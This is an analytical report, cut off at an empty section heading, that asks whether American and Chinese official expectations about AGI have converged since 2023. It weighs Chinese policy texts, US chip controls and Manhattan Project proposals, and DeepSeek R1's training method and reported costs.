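# Are US and Chinese expectations about AGI converging? The evidence since 2023

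## What an expectation about AGI is, and how to read one from public evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. American and Chinese companies lead the work towards it, and the two countries' officials have long talked about it differently. Many analysts think the US government expects AGI soon and treats it as decisive, while the Chinese government sees AI mainly as a tool for its economy. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) asked a dozen experts about this. One of them, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, said that in the United States AGI has always been "the anchor for how everybody sees AI", whereas Xi Jinping, China's leader, sees AI as enabling a huge number of industries. Whether that gap has narrowed since 2023 affects whether the two governments could agree to limit the technology.

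### The terms

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, a step beyond AGI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The phrase is now the administration's name for all AI, so an official's use of it doesn't show what they think about superintelligence.

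Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, with less and less human input. A model that is good at coding and research helps build its successor, the successor is better at the same job, and the cycle speeds up. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes this as the dominant theory in American labs of how AGI will come about. She finds that many Chinese scientists picture a slower loop, in which a system acts on the physical world through robots and learns from what happens. Two people who forecast "self-improvement" can therefore mean different developments and expect them years apart.

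A restraint deal is an agreement in which both states limit the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The term doesn't cover a hotline for AI accidents or a promise to keep talking.

### Four beliefs, often mistaken for one

People in the field often ask whether China is "AGI-pilled". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, defined the term in early 2025 as the belief that AI surpassing people in essentially all cognitive domains is possible and likely within years rather than decades. In practice, people use it to mean more than a view on timing. An expectation about AGI has four parts: when it will arrive, how much it will matter, how dangerous it will be, and who will get it first.

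American policy circles tended to adopt several of these at once. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how three ideas became popular together in those circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. A person can hold some of these ideas without the others. Sheehan, for example, thinks the competitive trap between the two countries is real but doubts that crossing some threshold of superintelligence would give China a decisive advantage.

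There is more disagreement about whether people who worry about AI's dangers must also expect AGI. ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer argues that Chinese worries about existential risk are a sign of belief in AGI, since nobody fears a machine they consider impossible. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan 2026) argues that Chinese policymakers don't expect superintelligent systems soon, and don't need to in order to take large-scale AI risks seriously. Chan is right about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, which require nothing close to AGI. The Believer has a point about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An official who warns of that probably expects very capable systems at some stage, but the warning doesn't show when.

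The parts of an expectation about AGI can change separately. Suppose that in 2023 the leaders of state A expect AGI by 2030, the leaders of state B expect it by 2050, and both expect A to build it first. By 2026, B's companies have done so well that B's leaders expect AGI by 2035 and expect B to build it first. The two sides' views on timing have converged, since their dates are now five years apart instead of twenty. But they now disagree about who will build AGI first, and that disagreement makes a bargain harder.

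Convergence here means that the difference on one of the four beliefs shrinks, whichever side moves. The gap would also have closed if A's leaders had lost confidence and pushed their date back to 2045. If both sides had brought their dates forward by five years, the gap would have stayed the same, even though both would sound more excited.

### Whose beliefs

"Beijing believes" is shorthand that can hide differences among Chinese officials and companies. ChinaTalk judged that its Skeptic had narrowly won the argument over whether China is racing to AGI, but concluded that the question "assumes a monolith where none exists". Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, had said that his firm's destination was AGI. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, had said that today's most powerful AI was far from it. The industry ministry listed "AGI" next to the metaverse in a funding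 round, for projects that planned data centres of just 1,024 chips. A year later, High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) found that tech leaders and researchers still talked openly about AGI, while policymakers did not seem focused on it.

Americans are no more united. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, was proposing a coordinated slowdown while Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy".

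At least four groups hold expectations about AGI that should be kept separate: top leaders, ministries, companies and researchers. Top leaders matter most for a restraint deal because they would have to sign it, and this is especially true in China. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described in *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022) how Xi has centralized decision-making across all policy areas. Companies matter because they build the systems, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has cautioned that their motives may differ from those of their home state. Researchers matter partly because their ideas reach policymakers. Qian traces phrases in China's 2026 five-year plan to language that Chinese AI scientists had used a year or two before.

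Some of the supposed gap between the countries probably comes from comparing a chief executive in San Francisco with a planning official in Beijing. A fair comparison would match leaders with leaders and labs with labs.

### From slogans to costly acts

Slogans are the weakest evidence of what people expect from AGI. An American cabinet secretary who warns of an "AI arms race" has committed himself to nothing. Slogans carry more weight in China, but outsiders can misread them. In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), Howard Wang of the RAND Corporation describes fixed formulas, called *tifa*, that leaders issue as directives and officials repeat word for word to show loyalty. When a provincial office repeats "AI Plus", the name of the State Council's August 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy and government, this shows that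 the office received the directive, but not what its officials think AI will become.

Counting words is an even worse method. Analysts emphasized that "security" appears 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one. Wang objects that a formula gets its weight from its origin and its place in major documents, and that its frequency in one text is little evidence of that weight.

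Speeches are better evidence because a named person takes responsibility for the words, but speakers choose those words for their audience. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic took this as evidence that China was not racing, while the Believer called it diplomatic rhetoric meant to avoid alarming the Americans. The sentence alone doesn't show who is right, so it helps to check whether the same line appears in instructions to Chinese officials. The same caution applies to Xi's call for AI that "always remains under human control", made at an international AI conference in July 2026 and quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Executives have audiences too. Qian notes that the head of the Chinese lab Z.ai set out his vision of AGI in an interview just before the company went public.

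Planning documents are useful evidence because they bind officials, but many people draft them, and a plan with something in it for everyone will support almost any reading. China's five-year plan of March 2026 contains a clause about exploring paths to AGI (translators dispute whether the Chinese term always means that). A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* pointed out that the subject gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages. By contrast, Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published before the plan, finds support for its title in a series of official texts, including an early speech by Xi whose blueprint, it says, "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". Inferring AGI ambitions from a text that doesn't mention AGI is a poor method, because no text could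 ever count against the conclusion. The opposite mistake is to treat Beijing's stress on deploying AI as proof that China is not interested in AGI, since a government can want both. The Wire China carried the complaint that analysts had done this.

Budgets are harder to fake, but AI spending can have purposes other than AGI. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years for AI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic found that this covers robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and the "low-altitude economy". On the American side, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced for 2026 at $650 billion. The firms can use or rent out the computing capacity it buys whether or not AGI arrives, and because the money is their shareholders', it is poor evidence of what the White House thinks.

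Low spending can also mislead. The Believer says that China has no giant clusters of AI chips because US export controls keep the chips away. The Skeptic replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small sites, which people convinced that AGI was near would not do. The Skeptic's argument is stronger, because how a government or company divides the resources it has reveals more about its expectations than a total that someone else limits.

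The strongest evidence of a belief is an act involving a sacrifice that a government or company would be unlikely to make without that belief. This adapts the idea of costly signals in CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, which are commitments that would hurt policymakers politically, reputationally or financially if they backed down. Chan gives the example of China's push into solar panels and electric cars. It could be about energy security alone, but China has plenty of coal, so the effort to move away from coal suggests that its leaders take climate change seriously. Even this evidence is not conclusive, since smog is another reason to burn less coal.

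To judge what an act shows about expectations, we need to consider both how much the actor gave up and whether anything else would explain it. In 2023 Baidu had to wait months for regulators before it could open its chatbot to the public. The delay had a real commercial cost, but worry about political content explains it at least as well as worry about runaway AI. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. As Qian points out, automating code is useful whatever one believes about AGI, though to Americans MiniMax's claim looks like the start of recursive self-improvement.

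Published research falls between the strongest and weakest kinds of evidence. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* compared China's stated AGI aims with scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most of the papers were on routine applications, but the study found a significant body of work on precursors to AGI and concluded that the aims were genuine. This is decent evidence about scientists, but not about the Politburo, the group of about two dozen leaders at the head of the Communist Party.

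### How authority is graded in Chinese sources

Chinese official texts have a rough order of authority. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) quotes former CIA analyst Alice Miller's rule that a comment's authority depends on its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy.

This report gives the most weight to Xi's own words, meaning the full text of a speech or an article under his name. Wang would rank collectively approved documents first, such as Party Congress reports and five-year plans, because leaders have already fought over every line. The two rankings conflict less than they seem to, since Wang also notes that the Party now checks its regulatory and policy documents against Xi's speeches. CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls the Party Congress report arguably the most authoritative document of all. The latest one is of little help on AGI because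 it dates from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

The next kind of evidence is the readout, a government's own published summary of a meeting. Readouts of Politburo study sessions matter a good deal here because the choice of topic can signal what the leadership considers important. At these sessions, an outside expert lectures the top leaders and Xi sets out the Party's line. But *Methodology*, the notes to an online collection of Xi's texts, emphasizes that a readout gives the summarizers' wording, not Xi's verbatim words. Fine points of phrasing in a readout therefore deserve less weight than they usually get.

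Plans from the State Council, China's cabinet, rank a little lower as statements of doctrine but are often more informative about what officials must do. *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, ranks below them. A speech by Xi keeps his authority when *Qiushi* prints it, but the authority of its other articles is harder to judge. In November 2026 it ran a warning that AI could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan thought this was the strongest such language in an outlet that authoritative, and adds that some may read it as only the journal's own view.

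Newspaper articles also differ in authority. Editorials in the *People's Daily* rank highest, followed by its "commentator" articles, and according to Wang both reflect views that the Central Committee has approved. Articles signed with pen names are harder to rank. Wang treats the *People's Daily* column signed "Zhong Sheng" as authoritative, while Michael Swaine, another veteran reader of these texts, came to rank it "at best" as a prominent kind of non-authoritative source. The *Global Times*, which Western reporters often quote, is a commercial paper and does not represent the views of any senior official.

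Scholars' statements carry the least weight, even when the scholars are well connected. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a lab director who had once briefed Xi, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was passing from weak AI to strong AI. Under Wang's rules, a signed article like that is semi-authoritative, meaning that it presents one of several views officials may be weighing. What scholars write in English for foreign readers deserves even less weight.

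Chinese Party leaders debate internally and publish once they have agreed, so a change in the top Party texts is strong evidence that arrives late, while the texts' silence on a subject is weak evidence. Washington has no comparable hierarchy of official texts. A president can contradict his own officials in a social media post, so the administration's orders and spending are especially useful evidence of what it expects.

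### The test

Expectations count as converging if US and Chinese actors of the same kind differ less on a specific belief than they did in 2023, and if the evidence goes beyond similar wording. ChinaTalk applied a similar standard to its own conclusion, saying that real change would show in the government or major investors radically centralizing resources while also changing their public tone. Statements alone, even from Xi, suggest only that expectations may have converged. Actions that take substantial resources are only slightly stronger evidence if they can easily be explained another way.

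| Belief | Would count as convergence | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| When AGI arrives | Chinese leaders gather scarce chips into a few huge training sites, or US officials stop planning around near dates | Both sides bring their dates forward equally; only company heads name dates |
| How much it matters | Chinese directives and money put AGI ahead of other technologies, or US leaders come to treat it as one industry among many | AGI stays a clause in a long Chinese list while US leaders still call it decisive |
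| How dangerous it is | Both governments pay to reduce the same danger, for instance by delaying a model; or both stop worrying | Shared phrases about "human control" with different dangers in mind, or with no rule or money behind them |
| Who gets it first | Leaders on both sides name the same likely winner, or both call the race open | Each side's leaders grow surer that their own country will win |

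## How Beijing and Washington spoke of AGI in 2023 and 2024

The Chinese side of the baseline rests heavily on one sentence in the Chinese readout of a Politburo meeting on the economy, held on 28 April 2023. Fynn Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translates its first clause as "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence". The rest of the sentence calls for an ecosystem that encourages innovation and for attention to preventing risks. The readout turns to AI only after passages on electric cars and charging stations. The English account from Xinhua, the state news agency, *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), opens with growth and the recovery from COVID-19.

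Heide says no Politburo readout had promoted such systems before. Irene and Westgarth write in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* that this also seems to have been the first time the term appeared in a statement attributed to Xi, though lower officials had used it for years. In 2019, the newspaper of China's top prosecutors ran an article on who bears criminal responsibility for the acts of "AGI robots".

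### What the Politburo's term means

The Chinese term is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally "general artificial intelligence", and translators disagree about how to render it. Jiang and Feng, reporting for the South China Morning Post, wrote that the Politburo wanted China to pay attention to AGI. Transformer prefers "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses, like electricity, more than a machine that rivals people. The first translation would mean that China's leaders adopted OpenAI's stated goal in the spring of 2023, and the second that they had noticed ChatGPT and wanted China to have something like it.

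William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at CSET, defended the first reading in an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*. They said the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same idea that his colleague Ben Goertzel had popularized in English as AGI. Their team has read thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term.

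That mostly settles what scientists mean by the term, but not what the Politburo meant by it five months after ChatGPT came out. The documents that followed the meeting are better evidence of that than a dictionary. Heide notes that the state-run *Economic Daily*, quoting the Politburo's sentence, defined the term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This describes more than a general-purpose tool, but it leaves out any comparison with human ability, which is the core of AGI.

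Within weeks, Beijing's city government issued two plans with the same term in their titles. They were mainly about large models like ChatGPT. The city considered the need for computing power "urgent", so it planned to pool and subsidize capacity from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre. It also planned to gather better training data, and it wanted research on other routes to general AI and on "intent alignment", or getting a model to do what people mean.

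The leaders most likely meant ChatGPT and whatever came after it. Heide calls the change a clear shift towards the kind of AI that OpenAI and DeepMind were building, and the city's plans support this. But the Politburo had not said that machines would match people, let alone when.

### The 2017 plan and the AGI institutes

Some analysts think Beijing committed itself to AGI long before ChatGPT. They point to the State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, which CSET reads as announcing an intent to build AGI and naming general AI as one of the keys to world leadership. But Heide says the plan and the documents after it rarely mention general systems. These claims are compatible, since a long plan can describe general AI as important and still be almost entirely about other things.

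The plan's main goals were industrial. It aimed for China's AI to reach "world-leading levels" by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that market forecasters were by then predicting an industry of about that size anyway. Some forecasters think AGI would push annual growth in income per person well above 100%. A government that expected anything like that would be unlikely to have set such an ordinary target, but a target from 2017 is weak evidence of what the government believed by 2023.

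The Chinese state did fund institutes whose stated aim was AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) dates from 2020. Its director, Zhu Songchun, had spent 18 years running a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles. BIGAI began hosting China's only national key laboratory for general AI in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the funding was not a reaction to American hype.

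A second cluster formed in Wuhan, an industrial city about 700 miles from Beijing. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) traces it to May 2021, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "General Artificial Intelligence Platform". The Institute of Automation opened a research institute in Wuhan that December, with plans for 200 staff. Peking University opened another there in November 2022 and made Zhu its chief scientist.

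Like many Chinese scientists, those in Wuhan thought an AI has to learn by acting in an environment, and that training on static text would not be enough. Peking University's institute therefore set out to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society with millions of inhabitants. Data from the city would make the simulator more realistic. The AI would learn from the simulator and help run the city better, and it would then learn more from the results.

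Hannas and colleagues take all this as proof that AGI is a national goal and that China is in a race for it. The institutes are good evidence of what Zhu and his fellow scientists think about AGI, but weaker evidence of what the officials who funded them think, because a city leader could want the practical benefits on offer without having any opinion about AGI. Zhu advertised the simulator for managing megacities and monitoring population flows, and the Institute of Automation's project began as a way to bring AI into local industry.

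### What 850 papers can show

CSET's study of Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022, by Hannas, Chang and two colleagues, is the most systematic attempt to check China's AGI claims against its scientists' work. They listed a dozen research areas, such as memory, common-sense reasoning and learning from very few examples, that might help overcome the known obstacles to AGI. They then searched Chinese and English databases for papers on each. Experts discarded thousands of papers on routine applications such as drones and self-driving cars, then looked for more work by the people who wrote the most interesting of the rest.

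The collection contained 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors. Chinese scientists were working in all 12 areas, and another 61 papers discussed AGI without addressing a specific area. Five closely linked institutions in Beijing, including BIGAI, accounted for about 70% of the collection. Foreign co-authors contributed, but most of the work came from Chinese institutions.

This shows that the research was real, widespread among scientists and concentrated in the capital. It can't show what share of Chinese AI research pointed towards AGI, because the analysts chose papers for pointing that way. They also didn't run the same search on American papers, so the study doesn't measure a gap between the countries. Work on robot memory or pattern recognition also has many uses unrelated to AGI. CSET warns that outsiders cannot reproduce the experts' selection and that states keep strategic research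 secret. The search did not focus particularly on large language models, which most American labs regarded as the way to reach AGI.

Government science funds supported some of the work, so officials at least tolerated the goal. But the collection is little evidence that any member of the Politburo had heard of AGI.

### From an atomic bomb to a productive force

The annual meetings of China's legislature and its main advisory body, known together as the Two Sessions, give a better idea of the mood among well-connected people. In March 2023 Zhu, as a member of the advisory body, called for a national AGI effort on the scale of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons and a satellite. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'* quotes him comparing AGI's influence to that of an "atomic bomb" in information technology. He said that six months earlier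 many Chinese experts had thought AGI was unreachable.

A year later that enthusiasm had faded. Premier Li Qiang's report to the 2024 session introduced an "AI+ Initiative", an early form of AI Plus, and most delegates discussed AI as a way to modernize factories. Yu found in *Two Sessions on AI* that most of them regarded AGI as a distant goal, detached from China's economic reality. Qian Feng, an engineering professor, called AI "merely a tool and means" for manufacturing. In *China's AI Strategy*, Will Rinehart (2025) cited the 2024 session and the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI as evidence that Beijing was racing to adopt AI, not to reach AGI.

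The main exception was Liu Qingfeng of the partly state-owned voice-recognition company iFlytek. He called AGI a "must-win" in the rivalry with the United States and asked the state to fund the research. Zhou Hongyi of the security company Qihoo 360 agreed with the majority that China should focus on applications, but he also warned that strong AI might escape control and threaten humanity. He wanted the government to work with firms that had AI security skills, such as his own, so he, like Liu, stood to gain if officials agreed with him.

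Zhu was still promoting AGI in 2024, but in different words. CGTN (2024), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, reported that he called it a typical example of "new quality productive forces", Xi's new slogan for growth through technology. He cited BIGAI's AGI "child" and said such systems would provide services in every part of life. His hopes for AGI had probably not changed in a year, but the official vocabulary had, and an institute director who wants funding will use it.

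The session as a whole is also best read as evidence of what delegates thought the leadership wanted to hear. Delegates don't make policy, since the legislature follows the Party's instructions and the advisory body only advises, but they have good reason to work out what the leadership wants. By March 2024, most had concluded that it wanted to hear about using AI in factories.

### What the Biden administration expected

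The clearest evidence of American expectations predates 2023. On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. It accepted lost revenue for American companies and the risk of Chinese retaliation, which made the ban a costly signal, but it is hard to say which belief it signalled.

WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* draws on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts. Some said AGI was explicitly on their minds. Some feared that a powerful system could help build a better one, so that a small lead would compound. Others worried about particular uses of AI, such as automated hacking or biological weapons, and still others about supercomputers for designing hypersonic missiles, a concern that has little to do with AI. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary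 whose department enforced the export controls, later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

Few US officials thought about AGI, but those who did were well placed. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* describes a small White House team that acted early on computing power, and four of the people who shaped the chip policy had worked at CSET. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, supported them. In 2022 he ran a planning exercise on how an AI arms race with China might go, and the possibilities it considered included the arrival of AGI, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*.

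In October 2024 the administration issued a national security memorandum on AI. Sullivan described its message in mid-2025 in *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said the United States led at the frontier but was "behind the curve" in using AI for national security, and that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments had to move faster. His emphasis on adoption is a reason to be wary of drawing too neat a contrast between American interest in AGI and Chinese interest in applications.

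The most repeated line about China's role in all this comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025): "Every move, every risk was calculated to keep China from beating us". The reporters wrote it to sum up private conversations with Biden's senior officials, and it is not a quotation from Sullivan. He gave them a more mixed message, that the government had to stay ahead of China, avoid a catastrophe, and try to agree a global framework with Xi. Days earlier, when a journalist asked him to name the greatest threat to the country, Sullivan talked about the speed of AI rather than China or Russia, and added "We have to stay ahead", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

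On the podcast, his explanation of the chip controls centered on China but was narrower than Axios' version. He said advanced chips can give a rival a military and intelligence advantage, so the United States shouldn't sell them to its main competitor. He added that large language models had changed the administration's view of what needed protecting, and that he would like to see the United States win the race to AGI.

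Sullivan was less certain about timing than the talk of a race suggests. He called transformative AI within a couple of years "a distinct possibility" that governments had to plan for, but would not say it was certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. He had trouble grasping the idea of recursive self-improvement producing a "nation of geniuses in a data center". Buchanan, who had been Biden's adviser on AI, sounded surer. In *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, an interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* in March 2025, he said the administration had been preparing for something that was "not going to arrive during our time in office".

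Both men spoke after leaving government, and Sullivan was by then defending his chip policy against Trump's changes. Still, their accounts fit what the administration did in 2022. A government certain that AGI would never come, or was fifty years off, would have had less reason to give up those chip sales.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went much further, urging Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report. The government would get authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give a top priority rating to the supplies they needed.

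One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". But the chapter's key findings on AI do not mention a Chinese AGI programme. They describe rapid Chinese progress and heavy investment, aimed at economic growth and at military uses such as drones and "cognitive warfare". According to the findings, the results were mixed, and the United States led in both AI models and total computing power.

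Lovely searched the 793-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the recommendations. He also found signs that the commission knew little about AI, such as references to a "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and a definition of AGI as both "as good as" people and better than the best of them.

A commenter named Seth objected that Lovely's own evidence was thin, because China's 2017 plan couldn't show what its leaders privately thought in 2024, and a secret decision to race would probably be recent. This is a fair point about the plan. Seth also doubted that China was racing yet. Lovely replied that if a commission set up to study China had looked for evidence of a race and found none, that was informative. He is right, provided that the commissioners did look, but the errors he lists leave some doubt that they did. Either way, no public evidence supported Helberg's claim.

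The idea had a history in the industry. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in a widely read essay that the Chinese Communist Party would start to take AGI seriously. He wanted the United States to race, but his warning assumed that Beijing did not yet take AGI seriously.

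### How wide the gap was

The two governments differed most on how much AGI would matter. American officials gave up valuable exports partly because some of them thought AGI could be decisive. China's leaders mentioned AGI in one clause of an economic readout and supported a modest set of institutes. They cared a great deal about AI, but they saw it as one of several technologies they expected to raise productivity and make China less dependent on other countries.

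Beijing and Washington also differed on timing, though the gap is harder to measure because no Chinese leader gave a date. Senior people in the White House thought AGI might be a few years away. In China, even Zhu, who wanted a crash programme, talked about competition over the next ten to twenty years, and most delegates in 2024 thought AGI too remote to plan around.

The two governments differed less on danger. The Politburo had mentioned risk in the same sentence as general AI. In July 2024 the Party published a document that Matt Sheehan, quoted by Lovely, called the clearest sign so far that worries about AI safety had reached its top leaders. Sullivan took existential risk seriously but found it "too imponderable" to put ahead of more immediate problems, and his team opened talks with China on AI risk. The two sides may not have feared the same things. Beijing's city government, for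 example, wanted security checks on models that could mobilize public opinion. There is no sign that either government held back a model for fear of losing control of it.

The two sides hardly differed on who would reach AGI first. The American commission and the Chinese both thought that the United States was ahead, although the Americans feared losing their lead and the Chinese feared never catching up. The head of a large state electronics company told the 2024 session that the difference was "still huge", according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top advisory body told AI gap with US is widening* (2024). Even Liu, the optimist, expected iFlytek to take six months to match GPT-4 and then to fall more than a year behind when GPT-5 appeared. Because the two sides already agreed, any large change in this belief since 2024 is more likely to have pushed them apart than together.

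A good deal of this gap was between American industry and the Chinese state rather than between the two governments. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan emphasizes that competing private companies drive AI development in the United States. The most confident forecasts came from those companies, and Chinese company heads and scientists like Liu and Zhu sounded much like their American counterparts when they talked about AGI. Sullivan thought Congress lacked urgency. But the chip controls were government policy, and no Chinese measure of those years shows a comparable concern with AGI. The governments did differ, but on the American side the difference depended on a small number of officials, nearly all of whom left office in January 2025.

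## DeepSeek's R1 and the reactions in both capitals in early 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that roughly matched the best American one in mathematics and competitive programming. Until then, people in both capitals had largely agreed that the United States was ahead. R1 gave them a reason to reconsider who would reach AGI first. It may also have given them a reason to expect AGI sooner, depending on what DeepSeek had achieved.

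### What R1 was

R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. It may write thousands of words, trying an approach, finding a mistake and starting again. This takes more computing power per question but gives much better results on problems with several steps. OpenAI previewed the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish the details of its training.

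DeepSeek did publish its method, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started from V3, a general model that the company had released in December 2024, and gave it maths and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. A simple program rewarded the attempts that reached the right answer in the right format, whatever the reasoning in between. Each attempt then got a score that compared its reward with those of the other attempts:

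score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes attempts like the right ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

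DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, without worked examples. Its score on the AIME, a difficult American maths contest for high school students, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its written reasoning also got longer and went back over earlier steps more often. But R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in ways that were hard to read, so DeepSeek added more rounds of training, some using written examples, to produce R1.

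R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, against 79.2% for o1, and the two models were also about equal in competitive programming. R1 scored lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and much lower on a test of factual knowledge (30.1% against 47.0%). So the common claim that R1 matched o1 is true mainly of problems with checkable answers.

DeepSeek also released R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under a licence that lets anyone run, change or sell it, while OpenAI kept o1's weights secret. DeepSeek charged 4% of o1's price for access to its own copy, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim. R1 also showed users its working, which o1 hid. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suspected that this was one of the main reasons R1 got so much attention, according to Willison (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. By 27 January,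 DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US app store.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The most widely repeated claim about R1 was that it had cost less than $6 million to train. The figure came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which estimated the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) used V3's figure when it gave "less than $6 million" as the cost of R1, though the combined cost of the two is still under $6 million.

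The chip time, at least, is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate the chip time for a model of V3's size and design, and got about 2.5 million hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The paper's dollar estimate is half of DeepSeek's because it assumes a lower price for chip time.

The main dispute was over what the figure left out. DeepSeek's report excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments, which can be large. *Olmo 3* (2025), which uses V3 as its example of a cost given as a single dollar figure, notes that such figures omit repeated experiments to find the right settings, constant testing, and days lost when the machines are unstable. DeepSeek's figure also excludes the cost of buying the chips. V3's final training run used 2,048 of them, while the analytics firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company used at least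 60,000 in all, according to Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*.

OpenAI told a congressional committee that it had "high confidence" DeepSeek had broken its rules against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek says that V3's training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it did not add such answers on purpose. If OpenAI is right, DeepSeek got part of its training from OpenAI for free, and R1 is weaker evidence that a Chinese company could have reached the frontier without an American one ahead of it.

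### Whether existing trends predicted it

Lin and Heim argue that DeepSeek's savings followed trends that were already well known. Better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, and chips have doubled in performance for the same price about every two years. Together, these cut the cost of a given ability roughly fourfold each year. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, so an equally good model should have cost about one-eleventh as much. Sam Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so the predicted cost is at least $9 million. The comparison is rough, but DeepSeek's $5.6 million, which covers only the final training run, isn't far from the trend.

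Amodei reached the same conclusion. In the essay that Willison quotes, he called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's". He thought the news was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected savings. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and wanted to keep chips from China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's work, but the other estimates support him.

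OpenAI had shown four months before R1 that reasoning models worked, and costs had been falling for years, so people who already followed the field had little reason to expect AGI sooner. They could still learn from R1 that a Chinese company was only months behind. People who hadn't followed the field, including most politicians and investors, learned all of this in the same week and could easily have confused one development with another.

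### The American reaction

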